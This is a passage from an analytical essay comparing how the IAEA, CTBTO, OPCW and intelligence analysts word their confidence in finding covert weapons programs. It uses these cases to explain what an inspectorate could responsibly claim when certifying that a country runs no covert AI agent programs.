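| Lavisan-Shian | Workers drilled a disc of uranium metal and processed the flakes chemically | No new samples, because Iran had levelled the site in 2003 and 2004 |

Iran denies any past nuclear activity or storage at Varamin or Turquzabad. It told the IAEA in 2023 that it had done everything it could to find out where the particles came from. The IAEA also calculated that more uranium was missing from metal production experiments in the 1990s than measurement error could explain, but Iran rejected the calculation.

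The IAEA stopped listing Lavisan-Shian and Marivan as outstanding issues, but it did not change its assessment of what had happened at either site. Iran offered a possible explanation for the particles at Marivan. At Lavisan-Shian, the IAEA decided that further effort was unlikely to achieve anything.

In June 2025 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, presented an overall assessment to the board. He said that Varamin, Marivan, Turquzabad and possibly other places had been part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that ran until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared material (IAEA, 2025). The Institute for Science and International Security (2025), an American research group, gives a slightly different list in its analysis of the IAEA's written report. It names Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin as parts of the program, and says the IAEA connected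 these three sites and Turquzabad with the missing material.

The assessment concerns the past. Grossi said that the IAEA could not determine whether material from Iran's old weapons program was still outside safeguards, not that Iran was running a covert one in 2025. Long after a program has ended, uranium particles can show that it existed, but not where the rest of the uranium went. Outside information also helped the IAEA decide where to look, and the agency took its samples while Iran was still applying the Additional Protocol. It might have found none of this with only the basic agreement and no outside information.

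### Iran after the attacks of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations. Iran told the IAEA the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors.

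In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. The IAEA reported in November that inspectors had since visited almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran but none of the bombed ones. On 20 November the board adopted a resolution demanding more information about Iran's uranium, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. As of June, inspectors had been able to work at only one of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities since the February attacks, the Bushehr power plant.

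According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency had lost track of an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which Iran held when the bombing began. This contains enough uranium-235 for more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA normally aims to detect a loss of such material within a month. In February 2026, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but the IAEA couldn't tell what the vehicles were carrying.

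In September the board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Reuters, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Grossi's next report, dated 13 November, described no improvement in access. The IAEA still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). By then, inspectors had been unable to verify the uranium enriched to 60% for 17 months. Six days after the report, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

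The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), which published a Persian version of the November report, correctly points out that the report does not prove that Iran diverted anything. Nobody has searched the bombed sites, so the lack of findings there since June 2025 should not much change how suspicious anyone is.

Iran's refusal of access might still be evidence that it is hiding a program. Iran says that the attacks, and American threats of more, have made normal inspections impossible, and a state with nothing to hide could worry that inspectors' reports would help an enemy choose targets. Suppose that Iran would refuse with probability 0.95 if it were hiding a program and 0.7 if it were not (invented numbers). The refusal would then raise a 30% suspicion to 37%. Someone who thought that no innocent government would refuse would raise it much further, so the disagreement is about how likely an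 innocent Iran would be to refuse.

### No known failure of the broader conclusion

Nobody has publicly shown that a state had an undeclared nuclear program in a year for which it held the broader conclusion. Iraq, South Africa and South Korea did not hold it during their secret work. Neither did Libya, which gave up a covert weapons program in 2003, or Syria, where Israel bombed a building in 2007 that the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor. Grossi (2025) reported in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that samples taken in 2024 at one of three Syrian locations contained processed uranium particles.

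How reassuring that is depends on the chance that a mistake would have become public by now. If each false conclusion had an independent chance e of becoming public, m of them would all stay hidden with probability (1 − e)^m. The table gives the largest number of false conclusions that would have at least a 5% chance of all staying hidden.

| Chance that a false conclusion would be public by now | Largest number consistent with no known case |
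|---|---|
| 80% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 25% | 10 |
| 10% | 28 |

In 2025, 75 states had the IAEA's conclusion. The estimate that 28 of them have covert programs is an upper limit, and hardly anyone believes the number is that high. But people doubt it because of what we know about the states themselves, and the clean record adds little to that unless a covert program is likely to be exposed.

Covert nuclear work has often taken many years to be exposed. South Korea's plutonium experiment took more than 20 years to surface, and inspectors found the particles at Varamin about 17 years after work there had stopped. The IAEA began drawing broader conclusions around 2000, and most of the 75 states first received one after 2005, so a mistaken conclusion from 2020 could easily still be undiscovered. Routine inspections played a minor part in several exposures. Iraq's program was exposed after it lost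 a war, South Africa and Libya disclosed their programs themselves, and Israel acted on its own intelligence about Syria.

Even if all the IAEA's conclusions were known to be correct, inspections might have contributed little to that record. States that want a covert program have good reason to avoid the Additional Protocol, or to stop applying it as Iran did. If each of the 75 states that received the broader conclusion had only a 1% chance of having a covert program, an agency that approved them all without looking would have a 47% chance of never being wrong. The protocol may still discourage cheats from seeking the conclusion, but this is different from catching those that do seek it.

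Measuring d directly would require states that had covert programs while the IAEA was applying the Additional Protocol and evaluating the whole country. Iran between 2016 and early 2021 comes close, although the program that inspectors traced had ended long before. The inspectors found signs of it, and the IAEA correctly withheld the conclusion. But one success in one attempt is statistically consistent with any d above about 0.03, and a foreign government's intelligence helped guide the inspectors.

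### Critics and the IAEA's replies

Criticism that the conclusion is subjective became prominent after 2012, when Russia and several other states objected to how the IAEA was extending its customized plans for individual countries. They feared IAEA staff would rely on intelligence from hostile governments and make political judgments about which states could be trusted. The IAEA replied in 2014 with a list of objective factors it would use to adapt safeguards to each state, such as the state's agreements, its nuclear industry and the competence of its national authority. It also said it would check outside information before using it.

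One factor on the list is how well the state cooperates, which reasonable people can disagree about. In the Iranian case, a laboratory in another country can test whether a swipe contains uranium, so a forged document from a rival could not have produced the uranium finding. But the claim that several sites belonged to one structured program depends on analysts' judgment about how the documents, images and samples fit together, and outsiders can't repeat that work without seeing the same information.

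Iran adds that its accusers are not neutral. In September 2026, its ambassador told the IAEA board that the board's June resolution was sponsored by the United States, which had bombed Iran twice in the previous year (Najafi 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). Iran also set out its objections in a long note. According to Tabnak, Grossi answered that the recent resolutions did not reopen the questions the IAEA had reported on in 2015, but concerned possible undeclared material that the agency had identified since 2020 and that Iran had still not explained. Whether inspectors have been inside a plant doesn't depend on how governments vote or why.

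The objection that the IAEA treats states unequally is harder to dismiss, because the IAEA now openly treats them differently. Under the approach that Gruemm defended, inspectors applied the same procedures to every state, and the intensity of inspection depended mainly on how much nuclear material a state had. That was fair in one sense, but it meant that before the Gulf War the IAEA spent more than half of its inspection effort in Canada, Japan and West Germany. Iraq had little declared material, so it got little attention. The IAEA's answer is that it now varies inspections according to what a state is technically able to do. This is a good answer as long as states with similar abilities get similar inspections, but outsiders can't easily check that because the IAEA does not publish its plans for individual states.

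Israel has bombed nuclear sites in three countries that had comprehensive safeguards agreements, but has no such agreement itself. The IAEA has a weaker answer to complaints about this, because it can only verify what a state has agreed to. Grossi told the board in 2025 that Middle Eastern governments still disagreed fundamentally about applying comprehensive safeguards to the whole region.

Critics who want the IAEA to state its level of confidence can also point to its track record. Because the IAEA has never said how confident it is, nobody can tell whether it has been too confident or too cautious. If it gave probabilities, they could be scored the way a weather forecaster's 90% chance of rain can be scored after enough days, although this would take much longer.

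Suppose the IAEA had declared itself 95% confident in its conclusion for each of the 75 states, and that any false conclusion had a 25% chance of being publicly known by now. The chance of no known failures would be 39% if the conclusions were 95% reliable and 83% if they were 99% reliable. The clean record would therefore favor 99% over 95% by only about two to one, so decades of experience would be a weak test of that stated confidence.

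## How other bodies word their confidence

The IAEA publishes the same sentence about every state that meets its conditions for the broader conclusion. Other bodies that look for hidden weapons word their findings differently. The network that monitors for nuclear tests states how large an explosion it can detect. The chemical weapons inspectorate has refused for more than twelve years to accept Syria's account. American arms control officials promised to catch violations that mattered. American intelligence analysts report a probability and, separately, how good their evidence is.

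| Form of statement | What it commits the author to | What would show it wrong | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We would detect any test above this size" | A high chance of detecting every such test | A larger test that the network missed | Smaller or muffled tests |
| "We cannot accept this declaration as complete" | Gaps that the state has not explained | Proof that the declaration was complete | Whether the gaps hide weapons or poor records |
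| "We would detect a violation that matters in time to respond" | A view of what matters and how long a response takes | A serious violation discovered too late | Every smaller violation |
| "A program is unlikely. Our confidence is low." | A range of probabilities and a rating of the evidence | Many such judgments failing too often | Whether this particular program exists |

### A published threshold

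The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996, but it cannot enter into force until nine more states ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia. Its organization, the CTBTO, already runs a monitoring network and has certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities. The network detects underground tests mainly with seismometers. Other stations record sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

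The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study from the US National Academies, defines the seismic threshold as the smallest event that the network has a 90% chance of detecting at enough stations to locate it, which takes at least three. In 2007, when 38 of the 50 main seismic stations were sending data, the threshold was magnitude 3.8 for the whole world and 3.4 for Asia, Europe and North Africa. For small explosions, the Council converted magnitude into yield with the formula

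magnitude = A + log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A is 4.45 where the rock carries seismic waves well, as in North Korea and most of Russia, and 4.05 where it carries them poorly, as in Iran. A magnitude of 3.8 therefore corresponds to about 220 tonnes of TNT in the first kind of region and 560 tonnes in the second. For Asia, Europe and North Africa, the figures are 90 and 220 tonnes.

These figures are for a device packed tightly against the surrounding rock. A tester can muffle the shaking by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. In its earlier report, from 2002, the Council considered decoupling difficult and likely to fail for all but very small tests.

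The CTBTO's claims have recently become more careful. In October 2025, the CTBTO (2025) announced that its network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet," a claim that a single missed test of any size would refute. In a statement of 6 February, the CTBTO (2026) instead gave a threshold of about 500 tonnes, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Its head, Robert Floyd, told the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw in April that he was "way less confident" about anything smaller, and he repeated the 500-tonne figure in August (Floyd, 2026). The CTBTO gave no probability with the figure in its February statement. The figure may be a cautious one for the whole world, since it is close to the Council's 560 tonnes for regions with poor rock.

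The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The smallest, in 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton and registered magnitude 4.1 at 22 stations. About two weeks later, a station in Canada detected radioactive xenon from it. The 2009 test registered 4.5 at 61 stations, but nobody reported radioactive material. In 2006, the US director of national intelligence wrote that air samples "confirmed" a nuclear explosion. In 2009, his office wrote only that North Korea had "probably" conducted one. The seismic signal was stronger in 2009, but analysts cannot tell a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one by its seismic waves.

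Six detections out of six are only weak evidence of how well the network detects tests near its threshold, because even the 2006 signal was 0.7 magnitude units above the 3.4 threshold for Asia. That makes it about five times as strong as a signal at the threshold. For tests like these six, the 95% lower limit on the probability of detection, d, is about 0.61. The network's screening rules, which set aside events that look like earthquakes, were a separate weakness. They nearly screened out both the 2006 and 2009 tests, and the CTBTO adopted new rules in 2010.

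### A dispute below the threshold

In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes the American evidence as a magnitude 2.75 seismic event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles away. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but an explosion, and that China had used decoupling to hide the explosion's size. China called the accusation groundless.

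On 6 February, the CTBTO said that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. On 17 February, the CTBTO (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events near China's test site that day, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, so the CTBTO could not assess their cause with confidence. The two statements are compatible, but anyone who read only the first could easily have thought it meant that China had not tested anything. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, lists three possibilities that fit the first statement: the test was too small for the network to detect, the analysts missed it, or there was no test.

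By the Council's formula, a tightly packed explosion of magnitude 2.75 at Lop Nur would be equivalent to about 20 tonnes of TNT. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organization that watches for nuclear tests, estimated tens of tons, but told Brumfiel that a large cavity could have hidden an explosion of hundreds of tons or even a kiloton. If the network had a detection probability (d) of 0.9 and no false alarms, someone who gave a 10% prior to an unmuffled test above its threshold should have lowered it to about 1% when the network detected nothing. The published threshold gives no d for a muffled test that shakes the ground like 20 tonnes of TNT, so the lack of a detection is hardly any evidence against what the United States alleged.

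The treaty provides for inspections that might settle such a dispute, but only once it is in force. The CTBTO says that final confirmation must come from evidence on the ground, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* (2025). The National Research Council thought that inspectors would very probably find evidence of a test above 100 tonnes if they knew the location well enough and nobody obstructed them. But 30 of the 51 members of an executive council would have to approve the inspection. The radioactive gases that inspectors would look for are also easiest to find within about 150 days, and any from 2020 at Lop Nur decayed long ago.

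Researchers can still test how well monitoring detects muffled, or "decoupled", explosions. Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment* reports that the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September 2026 to improve its detection of decoupled tests. Like planting mock programs for analysts to find, such experiments could help researchers measure d instead of guessing it.

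### A refusal to conclude

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American airstrikes. It declared 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website about the Middle East. In 2014 the declared chemicals left the country for destruction, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified that Syria had dismantled every production facility it had declared. The OPCW had certified only the destruction of what Syria had declared, but some people on social media concluded that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

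The OPCW never accepted Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons. Syria amended the declaration several times as investigators discovered omissions, but the OPCW (2026) stated in its 149th monthly report, in February, that because of numerous gaps and discrepancies it "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete." Al-Bab (2021) recounts that when Syria missed a 90-day deadline to resolve the outstanding issues, the other members suspended its voting rights, which they had never done to any state before, and Syria responded by cooperating less.

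This finding had stronger support than a search that found nothing, because it rested on contradictions that inspectors had uncovered. It committed the OPCW to the claim that Syria's account did not add up, but not to any estimate of how much Syria was hiding, or even to the claim that Syria still had weapons.

Syria's government fell in December 2024. Global Issues' *Syria* (2025) reports that the OPCW's director-general visited Damascus two months later and called the visit a reset after "eleven years of obstruction" by the old authorities. Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that an OPCW team searched "high-priority undeclared locations" in May 2026 and found dozens of undeclared chemical weapons. They included bombs matching those used in attacks in March and April 2017, and rockets of the type used near Damascus in August 2013. Arab News' *What the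 discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* lists the attacks. The new authorities arrested 18 suspects.

So the refusal was justified, and it was wrong to treat the destruction of the declared stockpile as proof of disarmament. But a similar refusal can be justified even when there are no weapons, as when Iraq could not account for some of its anthrax before 2003. Like Iran's refusal of access, gaps in a declaration are evidence of hidden weapons only to the extent that honest states are less likely to have such gaps than states hiding weapons.

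The OPCW's wording had left open whether Syria's declaration was merely incomplete or deliberately falsified. The SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, says the finds of May 2026 establish that the government falsified it on purpose, and argues that such systematic concealment could justify referring the case to the UN Security Council.

Publishing a refusal also carries little risk of error. The OPCW would have been wrong only if Syria's list had turned out to be complete, which is nearly impossible to prove. The OPCW (2026) still used the same wording in its report for the month to 23 May 2026, although the new government was helping it search. In Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, Syria's own ambassador to the OPCW doubts that his country will ever produce a 100% accurate declaration. If the OPCW required complete accuracy, it would have to refuse both a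 cooperative government with missing records and a deceptive one, so its refusal would no longer help anyone tell them apart.

### Violations that matter

Arms control officials in the United States have often accepted less than complete verification. Under the standard of "effective verification", usually credited to the arms negotiator Paul Nitze, a treaty is verifiable if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* applied this standard to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The CIA's deputy director said that verification exists to make sure a treaty serves its purpose, and that the chance of detection also discourages cheating.

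The standard replaces a single probability of detection with the probability that detection comes early enough for the other side to respond. Suppose a forbidden program needs five years to become dangerous, the other side needs two years to respond, and inspectors have an independent 30% chance of noticing the program each year. The probability that they detect it within five years is 0.83, but the probability that they detect it in the first three years, while there is still time to respond, is 0.66. If the program needed only three years to become dangerous, inspectors would have to notice it in the first year, and the probability of timely detection would fall to 0.3, even though their annual chance of noticing it had not changed.

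The INF Treaty eventually tested the standard. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) notes that on-site inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the two sides had eliminated all the missiles, and that American officials became aware of a Russian violation only after 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the Obama administration first raised the matter with Russia in 2013. Russia denied the violation and later deployed several battalions with the missile in question. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

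The United States thus knew of the violation for several years, so a defender of the standard could say that verification worked and diplomacy failed. A critic could answer that the warning did not stop the deployment. Both views fit the standard, because "in time to respond" can mean in time to protest or in time to prevent the harm.

"Militarily significant" is just as disputable. In the 1980s, the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* attacked the assumption that secret violations would gain the Soviet Union too little to matter, citing a new Soviet intercontinental missile, the SS-25, as a counterexample. According to the preface to a 1985 book by Krass, disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all. A treaty's opponents can always set a lower threshold for a significant violation than its supporters do.

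There is a similar argument about the nuclear test ban. Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2019) says that fear of undetected low-yield tests contributed to the American decision not to ratify the treaty in 1999. Experts at the CTBTO later said they were confident they could detect any "militarily relevant" test. Heritage Foundation's *International Monitoring System as a Nuclear Test Verification Tool* quotes that phrase but objects that the network can't detect every test. The objection is fair, because seismology can set a detection threshold in tonnes, but whether a test is militarily relevant depends on who is testing. The National Research Council thought that Russia and China could benefit most from very small tests, of up to about a ton, because they already have advanced weapons programs.

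Under this standard, the parties to a tools-only rule would have to agree in advance which hidden agents would matter and how quickly those agents could do harm. Otherwise, each side could wait until a hidden agent was found to decide whether the inspectors had failed.

### Likelihood and confidence

American intelligence analysts have to give a judgment even when they have no detection threshold. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, directs them not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong, and requires them to express probability in terms with fixed meanings.

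| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

A government told that a covert program is "unlikely" might relax, even though the analysts could mean a probability of 40%. The scale also has no term for 0% or 100%.

Confidence is a separate judgment about the basis for a probability estimate, such as the amount and quality of sources and how well analysts understand the subject. A paper from the National Intelligence University describes source quality as the main consideration, while some analysts also weigh how many assumptions they had to make and whether someone may be deceiving them. Policymakers have found the difference between confidence and probability confusing, especially when both judgments appeared in one sentence,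 which the directive now forbids.

To see the difference, suppose two analysts each begin with a 50% suspicion that a program exists, run searches that produce no false alarms, and find nothing. The first analyst has tested her search on mock programs and knows that d is between 0.55 and 0.65, with a best estimate of 0.6. Finding nothing lowers her probability that a program exists to 29%, and any value of d in that range would put it between 26% and 31%. She can report that a program is unlikely and, in a separate sentence, that her confidence is high.

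The second analyst has never tested his search. He thinks there is a 59% chance that it works very well, with a d of 0.95, and a 41% chance that the program's owners know how to evade it, which would make d only 0.1. His average d is also about 0.6, so silence lowers his probability to 29% too. If he knew the search worked well, his probability would be about 5%, and if he knew the owners could evade it, his probability would be 47%. He should report that a program is unlikely, with low confidence.

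A reader who had to bet today on whether the program exists could treat the two reports alike. But if both analysts repeat the same search and again find nothing, her probability falls to 14% while his falls only to 25%, because a second empty search also makes him suspect that his method doesn't work. He would learn more by testing the method. A government that can wait should therefore be less willing to make an irreversible decision based on his report than on hers, even though both use the word "unlikely".

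Low confidence doesn't mean that the program is more probable than the analyst said. If he thought it was, he should have given a higher probability. High confidence also doesn't make "unlikely" mean "almost no chance". The first analyst is confident in a figure that still leaves nearly a three-in-ten chance of a program.

In the dispute over Lop Nur, Yeaw stated a likelihood, saying there was very little possibility of anything but an explosion. Dando accepted that the seismic waves looked like those of an explosion but objected to the basis for the claim, a weak signal from one station. Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether the United States had other intelligence, so outsiders could not judge how much confidence his estimate deserved.

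Discovering one program does not prove an "unlikely" judgment wrong. Someone would have to collect many such judgments and check whether between 20% and 45% of the suspected programs turned out to exist. Percentages make this check easier. An article from the CIA describes an experiment, begun in January 1976, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency put percentages on the judgments in two of its main product lines. But when analysts base their judgments on a lack of evidence, any program that stayed hidden would count in their favor.

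Confidence levels are even harder to score because the directive doesn't define them numerically. Reviewers could at least check whether analysts revise their high-confidence judgments less often than their low-confidence ones. Under the directive, analysts should also name, where appropriate, the developments that would change their minds. An analyst who called a covert program unlikely because she had found no missing chips would have to say beforehand how many missing chips would make her reconsider.

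## What a statement of confidence about AI agents could claim

Suppose a tools-only rule is in force and an inspectorate has spent a year looking for covert agent programs in one country without finding any. To explain this result to governments responsibly, the inspectorate would have to state the smallest program it could have found, the period it examined, the access it had, its chance of detecting a program, the questions it could not settle, and the events that would make it withdraw the finding. Readers will fill any gaps with their own assumptions, as people did when they took the destruction of Syria's declared chemical weapons to mean that Syria had none left.

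### The smallest program

The inspectorate would probably give the size of a program in H100e and months, because it can count chips. That works fairly well for a training run, but for agents it matters more how many can run at once and what each can do, and both depend on the model. In a hypothetical case, 8 chips can run 20 copies of a certain model, so inspectors who can rule out programs with 4,000 chips or more can rule out 10,000 of these agents working together. If engineers then make the model run on a tenth of the chips, 4,000 chips could support 100,000 agents, and a program with 10,000 would need only 400 chips. The inspectorate would have to recalculate its threshold for every finding.

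A statement of confidence also needs a written test that separates forbidden agents from permitted tools. Krawec (2026) argues in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that verification works well only where formal benchmarks exist, and that AI has none yet. A rule might, for example, forbid any system that takes more than 50 actions in a row without a person's approval. Two inspectors who read the same log would reach the same answer, but a violator could evade the rule by paying someone to approve every action without looking. Baker and colleagues point out that even when inspectors can verify a technical rule, someone still has to show that it addresses the danger people were worried about.

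The inspectorate should also say whose programs it looked for. South Korea's government, for example, said it had not authorized the laser experiments at its own research institute. A finding about "the state" might cover ministries, the armed forces and their contractors but leave out a program run by five graduate students. Officials could tell interviewers a good deal about a government program but almost nothing about the students' work.

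### The period

A finding for 2031 that appears in June 2032 is six months old, and readers have to add the chance that someone has started a program since. If that chance is 2% a year, six months adds about 1 percentage point. But a small team could set up an agent within days on hardware it already owns, so small programs might start much more often. At 20% a year, six months would add as much as 11 points. An annual finding would therefore be more useful for large programs than for small ones.

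A covert program could also use agents made before the rule took effect. Companies already sell agents, and anyone can download the weights of some models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who kept a copy of the weights could run the model without doing any forbidden training. The inspectorate could truthfully report that nobody trained an agent in 2031 while thousands of agents from 2026 were still running. It should say whether its finding covers training agents, possessing them or using them.

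### Access

The IAEA draws its broader conclusion only for states that have accepted the Additional Protocol. An AI inspectorate could also tie each finding to a fixed list of access rights, and publish both the access it requested and the access it received. Baker and colleagues mention that an agreement could define a refusal of access as itself a breach, or that the other parties could presume it conceals a more serious one. The first approach would let the inspectorate report a refusal without guessing at the motive.

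Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors who can enter a data center and read its code have less need for special chips that report their own activity. But to recognize an agent, inspectors might have to read people's prompts, the model's answers and the software that connects them, which many governments would find much harder to accept than a count of machines.

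*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects to this kind of monitoring. It argues that if most business, engineering and politics comes to depend on AI, a government that can read AI traffic can watch almost everything. The plan would allow some services that keep no record of what their users type, but the critic considers this protection weak because it would cover only a tiny share of all computing. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share were private. That may be right if inspectors mainly worry about secret training, but under a tools-only rule, an agent could be running in any session they can't read.

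Some computers may never be open to inspection. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas such as weapons. A finding that no covert program exists would probably have to state that it does not cover the computers in warships and drones.

### Detection probability and unresolved questions

The probability of detection, d, depends on a program's size and hiding place, so the inspectorate should estimate it for each combination. Publishing every estimate would show a violator where to hide a program, so the inspectorate could publish only the lowest estimate for each size and state whether it came from tests or expert judgment.

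Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent layers of verification and think each one, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. The three technical layers still need much more research, so early findings would depend mainly on the other three: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence.

But all three layers depend heavily on what insiders say or write, so a team of five loyal friends might evade all three. The inspectorate should not calculate d as if the layers were independent unless it has evidence that they fail separately.

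The inspectorate helps readers more if it quantifies what it couldn't resolve. If it reports that it can't account for 1,800 chips, governments can work out the largest program those chips could support. They can't tell whether to worry if it reports only that "some discrepancies remain".

### Grounds for withdrawal

An inspectorate would withdraw its finding if it discovered a program. It should also withdraw the finding if the evidence no longer supports it, even when nobody has found anything suspicious. This could happen if inspectors lost access for two months, if analysts failed a test with mock programs, or if thieves copied the weights of a powerful permitted model.

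Technical progress could also undermine a finding, because more efficient methods let smaller programs do what governments had wanted to rule out. Alexander describes an extreme case in *Introducing Plan A*. He thinks that once someone can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware universities own, agreements between parties that don't trust each other become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered machines.

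The inspectorate should publish its grounds for withdrawing a finding before it issues its first one. Otherwise a country that has done nothing wrong will take every withdrawal as an accusation and lobby against it. The inspectorate would also need a phrase for cases between a clean finding and an accusation, such as "we can no longer draw a conclusion".

### Three sample statements

The first sample covers only hardware.

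> We have accounted for all but 2,000 H100e of the AI chips that we know entered the country by 31 December 2031. We draw no conclusion about what the chips computed, or about chips that entered without our knowledge.

To account for the known stock of AI chips, inspectors would need sales records, counts from the factories, site visits and cameras. They could make this statement sooner than any other. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centers that could be declared, and that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. A government could use the statement to put an upper limit on how much of the known stock a hidden site might be using, but not to tell whether the other chips were running agents.

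The second sample excludes large programs.

> We found no indication that anyone in the country ran a covert agent program with 5,000 H100e or more for at least three months in 2031. If such a program had existed, we would have had at least a 90% chance of detecting it, whether it used a hidden site or a declared data center. We were refused access to one military site with room for about 1,000 chips. We draw no conclusion about smaller programs.

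Besides accounting for chips, inspectors would need records from the declared data centers that let them tell agents from tools. They would also have to justify the 90%. To show with 95% confidence that d is at least 0.9, analysts would have to find 29 out of 29 mock programs, or 45 out of 46 if they missed one. Finding nine out of nine would support only a claim of "at least 70%". Each hiding place would need its own series of tests, because success at finding programs at secret sites does little to predict success at finding them inside declared data centers.

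No government will build 58 mock programs with 5,000 chips each, so inspectors would have to test parts of the problem, such as whether analysts notice an unexplained load of 7 megawatts or a false entry in the chip accounts. They would then have to combine the results using assumptions about how a real program would behave, and publish those assumptions with the 90% figure. If there are no false alarms, a government that had put the chance of a large program at 20% and accepted the 90% figure should lower its estimate to 2.4% or less, but should hardly change its estimate for smaller programs.

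The third sample is the one that many governments would want.

> No organized group in the country built or ran a forbidden agent in 2031.

To support a flat statement that no covert program exists, inspectors would have to know where every copy of every capable model was and what people were doing with it, including on personal computers, or have an extremely reliable way to find out who was lying. Neither was possible in October 2026. The IAEA makes similarly flat statements about whole countries, but only where it has had wide access. If d, the probability of detecting a program that exists, is 0.05 for a small agent program, an inspectorate's statement would mostly reflect what it believed before it looked.

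### How far the IAEA comparison holds

Krawec examines 24 tools the IAEA uses to evaluate states and asks whether each could have a counterpart for AI. She discusses three in detail and rates how feasible each would be.

The option closest to nuclear accounting is a hardware inventory report, modeled on the itemized lists of nuclear material that the IAEA receives. A company would confidentially declare a data center's chips, other processors, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates this low because no international body can demand such reports. She gives a medium rating to voluntary reporting, in which developers would disclose more about their computing, misuse of their models and outside audits. She rates a database of public information highest. The IAEA's database automatically collects news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media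 posts, and adds new entries twice a day for analysts to check. Independent researchers could build an AI version without anyone's permission, though Krawec concedes that it would always be incomplete.

The most feasible of these methods would do the least to expose a covert agent program. A team that is hiding will avoid publishing, and a developer that reports voluntarily can leave out whatever it likes. The hardware report would list machines for inspectors, but they couldn't tell from the list whether a machine was running a tool or an agent.

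Krawec credits the IAEA's success to cross-checking its sources, and inspectors could use the same method on large AI programs. Someone who declares too few chips also has to falsify the sales records and explain the electricity bill. A small team that runs an agent on an ordinary computer declares nothing and buys nothing unusual, so cross-checking may reveal no contradiction.

The table compares what inspectors would be looking for in each case.

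| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, with some measurement error | Yes, if they know how many chips exist | Only on machines they monitor |
| If someone takes it, is it missing from where it was? | Yes | Yes | No, because the thief can take a copy |
| How long does it take to convert from permitted to forbidden use? | Weeks to about a year | Almost no time | Minutes, if the software is ready |
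| What is left after someone removes it? | Particles that can last for years | Sales and shipping records | Logs, if anyone kept them |
| Is there an agreed amount that matters? | Yes, such as 8 kg of plutonium | No | No |

Copying is the most serious difference. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file that fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors could correctly count the copies in every declared data center and still miss one stored elsewhere. They would have to rely on security to stop copies from leaving those data centers. Scher and Thiergart suggest confining a model's weights to a few closely watched sites, and say this may be the only chance to monitor how people use the model. They also warn that developing security that withstands the most capable states could take many years.

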